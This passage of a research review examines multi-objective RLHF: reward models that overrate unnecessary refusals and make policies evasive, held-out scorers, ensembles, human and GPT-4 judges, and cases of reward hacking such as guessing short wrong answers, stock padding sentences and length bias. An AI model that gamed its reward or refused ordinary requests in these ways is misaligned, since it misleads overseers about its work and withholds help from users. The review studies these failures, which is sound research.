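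The share of gain retained under a held-out scorer can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. As an invented example, suppose the reference model's answers average 0 under both scorers, with the same standard deviation. The training scorer gives every refusal 2 points, while the held-out scorer gives 2 points for refusing a harmful request and −2 for refusing a harmless one. A policy that refuses everything gains 2 points under the training scorer on any set of prompts. Under the held-out scorer, it gains 2 points if all the prompts are harmful (100% retained), 0 if half of them are (0%), and −2 if none are (−100%).

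The refusals also affect how much the two objectives seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues scored HH-RLHF responses from the model before reinforcement learning and found a rank correlation of −0.652 between the harmlessness and helpfulness scores. At that correlation, a policy trained only on harmlessness in the normal-distribution model loses about 0.65 standard deviations of helpfulness for each standard deviation of harmlessness it gains. Some of this conflict is probably a false one created by opposed errors, because the harmlessness scorer rewards unnecessary refusals and the helpfulness scorer penalizes them.

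But the correlation on BeaverTails is almost the same, at −0.657, and the conflict there is mostly real, since fully answering a harmful request does harm. The correlation between the training scorers therefore can't be used to tell a real conflict from a false one. A better test would correlate scores from the training helpfulness scorer with scores from the held-out harmlessness scorer on the same responses. If much of the conflict on HH-RLHF is false, this correlation should be much closer to zero there than on BeaverTails.

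Other papers have drawn their fronts with the same harmlessness scorer. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) uses the same two GPT-2 scorers as the Rewards-in-Context paper, on an HH-RLHF task with 160,000 prompts and responses. On the harmless–helpful pair, its method, HaM, dominated Rewards-in-Context in one of three model set-ups, and in the other two neither method dominated. On harmlessness and humor, HaM dominated in all three. A method can score higher on this harmlessness axis by refusing more ordinary questions, so these results need the same check. That paper's models are smaller or older than LLaMA-2-7B, though, and may not have learned to refuse in the same way.

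### Do held-out reward models make the same mistakes?

Re-scoring can only detect errors that the held-out reward model does not share. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models differ when only their random seeds change. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seed determined each model's initial parameters and which sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned every model five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and keeping news summaries consistent with their sources.

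On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more on optimized responses. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, other reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored the winner somewhat lower, and those from other pretraining runs scored it much lower. The gap persisted with larger reward models. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue.

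Reinforcement learning on the summaries further reduced the rank correlation between reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation before training therefore probably overestimates how much of the gain remains when other reward models do the scoring.

A held-out reward model will overstate how much of a front survives if it shares a pretrained network with the reward model used in training. Even separate networks may have a lot in common if they learned from the same text, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Bai and colleagues' test with split comparison data understated overoptimization for this reason.

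An evaluator can also understate overoptimization if it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models used to train the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, a larger T5 reward model fine-tuned on those same comparisons and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. Policies trained with several reward models scored higher than policies trained with one under both evaluators. But win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and the T5 scores showed less of this decline, probably because the T5 evaluator had learned some of the same errors as the training reward models.

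Many public reward models share training data because they learn from HH-RLHF. OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, for example, combines it with three other datasets. Corrêa's harmlessness scorer may also have learned from it. *Aux-RewardModel* describes another reward model by the same developer, which has 125 million parameters and learned from HH-RLHF and a dataset about toxic responses. It is built on RoBERTa, so it does not share a pretrained network with the GPT-2 scorers, but some of its training data comes from the same annotators. Its accuracy on HH-RLHF comparisons is only 61.6%, where guessing would give 50%. If the scorer that Lee and colleagues used is similar, shared data would make MAESTRO's gains look more durable than they are, while low accuracy would make them look less durable. Their scorer evidently did not share the training scorer's error about refusals.

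*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, a 2026 paper on image generators, strikes out one method's held-out results because that method had trained on preference rewards closely related to the held-out ones.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging them should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. For best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, they compared the chosen responses with those of the starting model, using the larger T5 evaluator. Responses chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained network, and to 90% with one whose members came from different pretraining runs.

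Ensembles also reduced overoptimization during reinforcement learning. With single reward models, the T5 evaluator's score often fell while the training reward rose. This happened with ensembles from different pretraining runs only when the members were the smallest size.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had been more optimistic about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein and colleagues say that the earlier study used synthetic preference labels, while they used human labels and also looked for specific faults in the responses. Human annotators have habits that every member of an ensemble can learn, so Eisenstein and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for reward models trained on human comparisons.

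Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that ensembles did not prevent. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original posts. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less informative.

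Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree usefully about close comparisons similar to those in the training data, but may all extrapolate in the same way far from that data. If so, agreement between reward models is weakest as evidence in the region that heavy optimization reaches. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that reward models fine-tuned from a common base may develop such correlated errors.

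The same limitation applies to an ensemble of held-out scorers. In the normal-distribution example, where each scorer's errors have a variance of 1, suppose that 0.6 of that variance comes from an error common to all scorers. The share of the gain that appears to survive would be 80% when measured with one held-out reward model and 87% with the average of five, but the true figure is still 71%. Averaging reduces the scorers' private errors, which lower the estimate, but leaves the common error, which raises it. Adding more scorers of the same kind therefore makes the estimate steadier but less accurate.

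Reward models typically score one response at a time, so they cannot detect that a policy's responses have all become alike. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measured this loss of diversity in an image generator. Within 30 steps of fine-tuning, the average score from ImageReward, a held-out scorer, rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on one set of prompts, while a measure of diversity among images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. Later in training, ImageReward reached about 1.2 while diversity stayed near 0.16. The paper reports held-out rewards but does not use them to measure reward hacking. A language model that gives nearly the same polished answer every time could keep its whole reward gain under any number of such scorers, so detecting the loss of diversity requires comparing several responses to the same prompt.

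## What do human raters and language-model judges find?

Human raters and language-model judges have mostly agreed with reward models about which method is best, but they have agreed less about the size of the gains. They have usually judged only a few points on each front, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to rate every point on a front that reward models had also scored.

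People and judges usually compare two responses and pick one, so their verdicts come as win rates or as Elo ratings. If model A's Elo rating is D points above model B's,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. The scores of a reward model fitted in the standard way therefore predict roughly how much human ratings should rise, and a smaller rise suggests that the scores are inflated. Anthropic compared the two for its early assistant, but papers that plot Pareto fronts rarely do.

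### Crowdworkers rate a front

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) plotted helpfulness against harmlessness and measured both with human comparisons. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A language model compared pairs of responses using 16 written principles, and its choices became the harmlessness data for the reward model. The helpfulness labels still came from people. For comparison, they also trained one policy on human labels for helpfulness alone and another on human labels for both objectives. All the policies on the plot had 52 billion parameters.

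Crowdworkers wrote their side of each conversation and at every turn chose between responses from two models. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 evidently for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models of various sizes. If the comparisons were spread evenly across the snapshots, the standard error of each rating is roughly 12 or 13 Elo points.

The points on each curve are successive snapshots from one training run, so this front shows the effect of longer training, not of different objective weights. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels.

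Late in training, crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings fell for the policy trained on human labels for both objectives. But a language model trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, scored the same policy as becoming steadily less harmful. It scored 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that the policy had become more evasive. They had told the crowdworkers that, when two responses were equally harmless, to prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained the objection. But the people whose ratings trained the harm scorer had rated only how harmful a conversation was, so a flat refusal would have looked fine to them.

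Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had not received this instruction either. Their labels often favoured evasion, and the policy's reward model was trained on those labels. The late fall in harmlessness is therefore partly due to the change in instructions. Anthropic had also switched from workers recruited mainly through Upwork and MTurk to workers from Surge AI. The harmlessness gap between the policy trained for helpfulness alone and the policy trained for both objectives was much smaller in the new ratings than in Anthropic's previous paper. Human ratings from different papers are hard to compare unless the instructions match.

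Policies could also be over-trained with AI feedback, which made them harsh with users or led them to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts. This reassurance becomes a problem when it appears in nearly every conversation, but pairwise ratings can miss the repetition because a crowdworker who sees the sentence in one conversation may find it kind.

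When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. A label with probability p trains the reward model toward a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)) between the responses, which is 4.6 points at 99% but only 0.4 at 60%. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% seemed to help, and the policies gave less extreme responses. The researchers judged this by the general effect on the responses and did not measure it with ratings.

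Outputs also became more template-like during training in one of the 2026 experiments with rubrics, which used newer models and a different kind of reward.

### People and GPT-4 judge the same models

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports ratings from crowdworkers and GPT-4. Its method raises a helpfulness reward while trying to keep a learned measure of harm, called the cost, below a threshold. The researchers applied it to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new comparisons each time. The table shows the third-round model's Elo gains over Alpaca-7B and the win rates those gains imply.

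| Objective | Crowdworkers | Implied win rate | GPT-4 | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | 89% | +245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | +238 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

The paper calls the two sets of ratings almost consistent, and they do agree on the direction of change, but the helpfulness gain is about 50% larger in the crowdworkers' ratings than in GPT-4's. The crowdworkers' ratings improved more for helpfulness than for harmlessness, while GPT-4's improved slightly more for harmlessness. Crowdworkers also labelled individual responses as safe or harmful, and the harmful share fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

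The Safe RLHF team also trained a reward model and a cost model on comparisons from all three rounds, to evaluate new policies quickly. The reward model agreed with 74% of test comparisons and the cost model with 70%. Their scores moved in the same direction as the ratings, with harm falling first and helpfulness rising most clearly in the third round. This supports the ratings only modestly, because both models were trained on human labels from the same project.

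The three rounds produced a sequence of models, not a front. The team came closer to a full front by training policies on the reward minus ν times the cost, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. These values cover almost the whole range from pure helpfulness to pure harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each policy with Alpaca-7B on both objectives. Policies with extreme values of ν gained on one objective but lost on the other, and those with ν = 1 or 2 still did worse than the Safe RLHF model. The win rates for this sweep came only from GPT-4, so they don't show whether human ratings would produce the same front.

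Later work suggests that the large gains depended partly on the starting model. When Li and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, its harmlessness score rose only from 1.78 to 1.83, and the share of responses that the cost model classed as harmless fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. They think the model started so close to the threshold that training soon put little weight on harm.

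### Language-model judges in later papers

Later papers on multi-objective training have mostly relied on language-model judges. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which trains one policy for all weightings. The prompt includes the weights, and the policy generates two responses. Reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one for DPO training. Because a policy can learn to exploit these reward models, the researchers added a test with a separate judge. The test follows earlier work on a method called Conditional Language Policy.

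| Study | Judge | Points tested | Comparison with reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai, Kadavath and colleagues | Crowdworkers, 18,409 comparisons | Training snapshots | A learned harm scorer missed a late fall in harmlessness ratings |
| *Safe RLHF*, three rounds | Crowdworkers and GPT-4 | Four successive models | Same direction |
| *Safe RLHF*, fixed weights | GPT-4 | Seven weightings | GPT-4 win rates only |
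| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4 for harmlessness, GPT-3.5 for helpfulness | Six weightings | Similar front, but from different models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1,000 responses | Two of eleven weightings | Same method first |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, 212 prompts | None on the front | Clear preference between two models with similar scores |

Zhou and colleagues used language-model judges to evaluate a range of weights across the front. GPT-4's content policy ruled out rating how helpful an answer to a dangerous request was, so the older GPT-3.5 did that part. MODPO's front was better than MORLHF's, much as in the synthetic experiment. But the models in the synthetic experiment were trained on labels from the gold reward models, and those in the judged experiment on human labels, so the similar results can't show how much of any particular model's gain survived under the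 judges. The paper lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

The way Zhou and colleagues chose their points may also inflate the fronts. They tested each model every tenth of a pass through the data and left out results that were not on any front. Picking the best of several noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance. On 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints would look about 8 points better than it is. Both methods went through the same selection, so it affects the comparison between them less than the absolute win rates.

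Gupta and colleagues tested policies at weights of 80/20 and 20/80. Gemini compared each pair of responses in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it favored the same response both times. A method won a prompt if its response was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than each competitor's. If the 1,000 responses answered 1,000 different prompts, the standard error of each lead is at most about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain the smallest leads but not the largest. Each method had only one training run, which adds uncertainty that more prompts would not reduce.

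MO-ODPO also leads on the reward-model fronts, except that ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each objective separately. ODPO Soups trains one policy per objective and averages their parameters. Its high scores were at the ends of the front, where each policy had trained against a single reward model, and the judge did not test the ends.

The test also seems to judge only the objective that each weighting favours, helpfulness at 80/20 and harmlessness at 20/80. If so, a policy that gave dangerous answers at 80/20 would not be marked down for them. The test would then show whether a policy can follow either preference, but not how much of one objective it gives up for the other.

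P-MORL, a reinforcement learning method adapted from the Personalized Soups paper, was the closest competitor according to the judge. When asked for factual summaries, P-MORL added a "The post is about" sentence to most of them, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. A judge that compares one pair of summaries at a time has little basis for penalizing such a sentence.

GPT-4o preferred the GAPO variant that divides each objective's gradient by its length to the one that divides by the length squared, although reward models scored the two almost equally on HH-RLHF prompts. The choice of prompts, rather than a difference the reward models missed, could explain this disagreement, because the same reward models gave the first variant a higher score on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts (7.70 against 7.24). GPT-4o's win rates also have standard errors of around 4 to 5 percentage points,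 because they are based on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness.

Two other papers also use a language-model judge alongside reward-model scores. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) plots fronts using open reward models and reports GPT-4 win rates against the base model. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) compares reward curves and uses GPT-4o as a judge.

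Win rates against a base model can understate the difference between two methods when both are near 100%. If method A beats the base model 95% of the time and method B beats it 90% of the time, their odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should then beat B in 68% of direct comparisons. If the win rates were 55% and 50%, also five points apart, A should beat B in only 55%. A small difference in win rates therefore doesn't always mean that a method's advantage under the reward models has disappeared.

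Most of these judge checks come from papers that propose a method, and in each of those papers the new method did better. The checks are still useful evidence, but one that contradicted a paper's main result would have been less likely to appear. The translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues showed a clear reversal, with GPT-4o-mini preferring the untrained model to one whose readability reward had risen sharply. The latter was trained with the ordinary method, which was the baseline the researchers wanted to improve on.

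### A study with users

In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) report a user study in which their method satisfied diverse preferences better than the baseline methods did. The method builds a library of utility functions, each of which values a set of reward scores differently, and trains a policy to respond to a token that stands for one of these functions. It also produced the best fronts in separate quantitative experiments.

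A user study tests whether people get the kind of response they asked for, which Pareto fronts don't measure. Li and colleagues note that the field has no widely used way to measure this. But satisfaction with a response doesn't show whether its helpfulness or humor score is inflated, so it can't replace separate ratings on each axis.

UC-MOA can also use human ratings to choose a utility function. The user scores a few example responses, and the method picks the function whose values come closest to those scores. Every function in the library must rise when any reward score rises, so the ratings can correct the balance between objectives but not an error in a reward model. If a reward model overrates padding, for example, a user who dislikes padding can get a function that gives that model little influence, but not one that lowers a response's value when that model's score rises.

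### Biases in the question and the judge

Judges and reward models may both favour long responses. To test the effect of length, Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 points per token from reward scores that ran from about 0 to 1. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, so the longest lost about a quarter of a point. MO-ODPO still had the best front, but the fronts moved much closer together, which suggests that part of its lead came from longer responses. The researchers did not adjust the judge's verdicts for length.

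Showing each pair in both orders removes a preference for whichever response comes first, but not a preference for longer responses. Suppose a judge gives a bonus of 0.4 reward points to the longer of two equally good responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer one wins 60% of the time in either order. If the reward model has the same bias, both will show a gain when responses get longer but no better.

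The wording of the question can also introduce bias. For Reddit summaries, one of the rewards that Gupta and colleagues used measures whether the original post supports the summary. Because this reward tends to be higher for short summaries, they asked their judge which summary captured the relevant information more concisely, not whether the post supported it. A policy that had learned to raise its factuality score by leaving things out could do well on this question. For summary quality, they asked which summary was better and more comprehensive, which gives longer summaries an advantage.

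Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid length bias, but their criteria for helpfulness included completeness and depth of explanation, which longer answers can meet more easily.

A judge may also have learned from the same data as the reward models. HH-RLHF has been public since 2022, so later language models could have trained on it. Gemini and the PaLM 2 models it judged both come from Google and may have other things in common.

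The choice of prompts affects how much helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues judged both on the same prompts, which were meant to provoke harmful answers, and told the judge to ignore harm when rating helpfulness. A full answer to a dangerous question therefore counted as helpful. Li and colleagues used separate prompts for the two objectives, with mostly harmless questions for helpfulness. A policy that answers every harmless question well and refuses every dangerous one would look very safe but useless on the shared prompts, and would do well on both objectives on the separate sets.

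Human raters also disagree with each other, and in *Safe RLHF* they disagreed more about which response was better overall than about which was more helpful or safer. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% on overall preference. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the helpfulness and safety labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A likely reason is that raters giving an overall preference must decide how much each objective counts, so two people who agree that one answer is more helpful and the other safer can still choose differently.

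That is encouraging for building a Pareto front from human ratings, since each axis needs a separate judgement anyway. But raters can agree on a judgement that isn't valid. Even if Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had all agreed that a flat refusal was the less harmful response, training on their labels would still have made models evasive.

Disagreement between raters also makes gains look smaller. If two raters make independent errors and each picks the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 69% then corresponds to p of about 0.81. If one policy is more helpful on 80% of prompts, such raters would prefer it on only 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.19, or about 68%, of them. A consistent, unbiased judge would prefer it on 80%. A human win rate below a judge's therefore does not by itself show that the judge overrates the policy.

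In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers reported a larger gain in helpfulness than GPT-4 did. Random errors by the crowdworkers cannot explain this difference. Errors by GPT-4 could have shrunk its estimate, or the crowdworkers and GPT-4 may have used different criteria for helpfulness.

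## Does using several rewards prevent reward hacking or cause it?

Using several rewards can either prevent reward hacking or cause it. If two scorers make different mistakes, a response that exploits an error in one will often score lower on the other, so the second scorer makes exploitation harder. But if one reward is much easier to earn than another, training on their sum can produce a policy that earns the easy reward but little of the hard one, even when both scorers are accurate. There is good evidence for both effects, although some of the best evidence for the first comes from policies trained on a single score.

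### Teaching one scorer several attributes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that a policy scored on several attributes has to improve on all of them. However, an average score can rise even when most attributes get worse. If one of five attribute scores rises by 5 points and the other four fall by 1 point each, the average rises by 0.2. When scores are averaged, extra attributes stop an exploit only if it lowers their total score by more than it raises the total of the others.

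The SMORM method trains one language model with two outputs. The first is an ordinary reward score, learned from comparisons. The second predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and is trained to minimize squared error on rated responses. Both outputs are linear functions of the same internal representation, so what the model learns from the ratings can also improve the reward score.

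Zhang and colleagues tested the method on prompts unfamiliar to the reward models. They trained the reward models on two datasets, Skywork80K for comparisons and HelpSteer2 for human ratings, and optimized the policies on prompts from a third, Unified-Feedback. A gold reward model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, scored the results. The reward models and policies started from gemma-2B-it, which has about two billion parameters, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

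Two existing defences did poorly. With ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality, the gold score fell during PPO. With GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, the gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n sampling as n grew. Combining the scores of two separately trained reward models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, worked well under PPO. Under best-of-n, the pair did worse than the comparison model alone because the weak attribute model made the combined score worse. SMORM had the highest gold scores in both tests.

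With 400,000 training comparisons, SMORM's single score was 83.2% accurate on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark outside its training data, compared with 73.4% for a standard reward model and 76.8% for an ensemble. On MT-Bench, its accuracy was 73.4%, slightly below the ensemble's 73.7%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the response from the policy trained with SMORM over the one from the policy trained with the standard reward model on 71.3% of 500 prompts. Its instructions mentioned level of detail, so longer answers may account for some of that result.

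The SMORM policy in this comparison trained on the single score alone, and in the gold-model tests, adding the attribute scores to the reward made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the ratings taught the reward model, and much less from making the policy satisfy several scores. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If the attribute ratings tend to rise with the single score, then under some technical assumptions

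average predicted attribute score ≥ c × single score − ε

for some constants c and ε. A high single score then guarantees a minimum average attribute score. But the guarantee says little if ε is large, and the predicted attribute scores may themselves be wrong.

They also used SMORM's attribute scores to examine what the policies had learned. Training against the standard reward model raised the scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against SMORM's single score raised all five. The first result is reasonable evidence of exploitation, since SMORM had no part in training that policy. The second result is weaker, because the same network supplied the reward and rated the attributes.

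A stronger starting model also helped. When the reward models started from Mistral-7B, even the standard reward model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still did better.

Extra rewards can also target known exploits. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), a composite reward for medical question answering made models with three billion parameters less likely to answer directly or ignore the required structure, while accuracy remained good. For image generators, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that using several rewards delays hacking and makes it less severe, but does not prevent it in long runs.

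### Averaging parameters

Another defence averages the parameters of several reward models. The best-known version, WARM, starts every reward model from the same network and trains each with different settings. If training changes the shared starting parameters θ₀ only slightly, by δᵢ for model i, then

r(θ₀ + average of δᵢ) ≈ average of r(θ₀ + δᵢ)

The averaged model therefore behaves roughly like an ensemble, but needs only one model's computation to score a response. Like an ensemble, it should still make the errors that all its member models share.

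*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares defences against reward hacking on Gemma2-2B trained with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, the training reward kept rising while the policy's win rate fell. WARM reduced the decline over one pass through the data, but ODIN and several other methods did not prevent it. The paper's own method, which reshapes the reward, finished with the highest win rate.

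WARM fails in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), where every reward model prefers biased responses to unbiased ones. Under PPO, biased responses became more common with all three reward models tested, and much faster with WARM than with the other two. Under best-of-n sampling, the three behaved almost identically.

Rewarded Soups instead averages policies that are each trained on one reward. This may have an advantage besides the one the paper's lemma describes, because an easy reward cannot crowd out a harder one during training. But a policy trained only on an easy reward may contribute little of use to the average.

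### Why the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues show how combining rewards can cause a failure of its own, using a model small enough to solve. For each prompt, the policy chooses one of three actions. Two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, then score the result. Suppose that they measure correctness and brevity:

- Doing nothing useful earns neither reward.
- A short guess always earns the brevity reward, and is correct with probability η.
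- A full attempt is both correct and brief with probability η. Otherwise it is long, and is correct with probability ρ.

If the rewards are added, the guess earns 1 + η on average and the full attempt earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The guess earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more, which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the full attempt is correct 91% of the time and the guess only 10%. The guess still earns more, 1.10 against 1.01, because it always earns its intended reward and the full attempt sometimes does not.

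Their theorem extends this result to every symmetric rule for combining the rewards, as long as earning one reward gives a higher total than earning neither. A rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged. Under any such rule, GRPO drives the probability of the short guess to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The proof uses the average update at each step and ignores sampling noise.

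In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of making a full attempt and a 5% chance of guessing. It first shifts towards full attempts, but guessing later comes to dominate. If the true objective gives correctness 90% of the weight, the objective's value rises during the first phase and later falls to 0.19, although full attempts would have earned 0.83. The curve looks like ordinary overoptimization even though both scores are accurate throughout.

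The model leaves out an important part of real training, which is that the policy can get better at full attempts as well as choose them more often. If ρ rose with practice, the guess's lead would shrink, but it would not disappear until every full attempt succeeded.

### Short answers and fast programs

Li, Woo and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems. They gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for a response shorter than 200 tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts. The next two columns give the share of single responses that were correct and the share that were brief.

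| Training reward | Pass@4 | Correct | Brief | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.503 | 0.199 | 310 |
| Both, added equally | 0.220 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 9 |
| Both, weighted 90/10 | 0.213 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 9 |
| Credit only for the lower of the two | 0.219 | 0.205 | 1.000 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.000 | 9 |
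| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 0.438 | 0.705 | 175 |

With the rewards added, the model stopped showing its working and guessed. A smaller model trained the same way answered "1" when asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, but the correct answer is 4. The starting model scored lower than the guessing models, probably because it often reached the 512-token response limit before finishing. The model trained on correctness alone is therefore a better comparison than the starting model.

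Giving brevity only a tenth of the weight made no difference here because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. Suppose a group has eight responses, none correct and two brief. The brief ones earn w, the weight on brevity, and the others earn 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the brief responses get 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. In groups with no correct answer, which are common on hard problems, a small weight on brevity therefore favors brief responses as strongly as a large one.

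Adding a KL penalty, which the main runs lacked, did not help either. A weak penalty in the equal-sum run left correctness at 0.203, and a strong one kept the model from learning much.

The last row of the table is their remedy, called Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With each reward equal to 0 or 1, it uses

reward = correct × (1 + λ × brief) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct brief one 1. In the three-action model, TAG provably leads GRPO to full attempts whenever they have some chance of succeeding without satisfying both rewards. On Qwen3-4B, TAG cut the average response length by 44% compared with correctness-only training, but lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points.

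TAG decides which reward should control the gate by briefly training a separate copy of the model on each reward. It chooses the reward that changes the model least, measured by KL divergence per token, on the theory that exploits require unusual behaviour. This method picked correctness in every experiment, but Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not prove a reward is trustworthy.

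TAG also requires one objective to take priority, which limits its use for Pareto fronts. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no obvious order of priority. λ is also not a substitute for a weight vector. On a smaller Qwen model, correctness only moved between 0.254 and 0.282 when λ changed sixteen-fold.

The programming experiments gave one reward for passing all the tests and another for finishing within 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.459 before training. It rose to 0.593 with the correctness reward alone and 0.595 with TAG, but fell to 0.350 when the two rewards were added together. Simply adding the speed reward to the correctness reward therefore made the model worse at programming than it was at the start.

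The collapse was less uniform in other models. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, some Llama models trained on combined rewards kept correctness between 0.55 and 0.62 by fitting their reasoning within it. Training on correctness alone reached 0.766. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model briefly collapsed to bare answers under added rewards, then partly recovered and finished at 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone.

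### Equalizing or adjusting the rewards

In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them, outperformed ordinary GRPO at translation and instruction following. *GDPO* (2026) takes a similar approach but also normalizes across the whole training batch, and it reports better correctness and formatting when models call software tools.

Separate standardization does help a rare correct answer. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one correct but long answer, four brief, wrong guesses, and three responses that are neither correct nor brief. Ordinary GRPO gives the correct answer and each brief guess the same credit, 0.77. MO-GRPO gives the correct answer 1.65 and each brief guess 0.62. But the four guesses together still get 2.49, so the group pushes the policy further towards guessing. If the group contains no correct answer,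 the correctness reward has no effect.

Li, Woo and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because the method does not combine the rewards into a single total before standardizing. In their calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO could lead the model to abandon full attempts when η was below about 0.18, and above that the outcome depended on the starting probabilities. In their experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed on Qwen3-4B almost exactly as the plain sum did, which is stronger evidence against it than the calculations.

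*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in another Qwen3-4B model, trained on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Once most responses look like this, few groups contain a correct answer to learn from, so training has difficulty recovering.

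The AMRP method changes the reward weights during training. It gives more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
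| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

DRBO-delta is an earlier method that favours whichever rewards have recently improved most. AMRP was the only one of the three training methods that improved the model's accuracy. With GDPO in place of GRPO, equal weights gave an accuracy of 52.54, so standardizing each reward separately recovered most of the lost accuracy, but not all.

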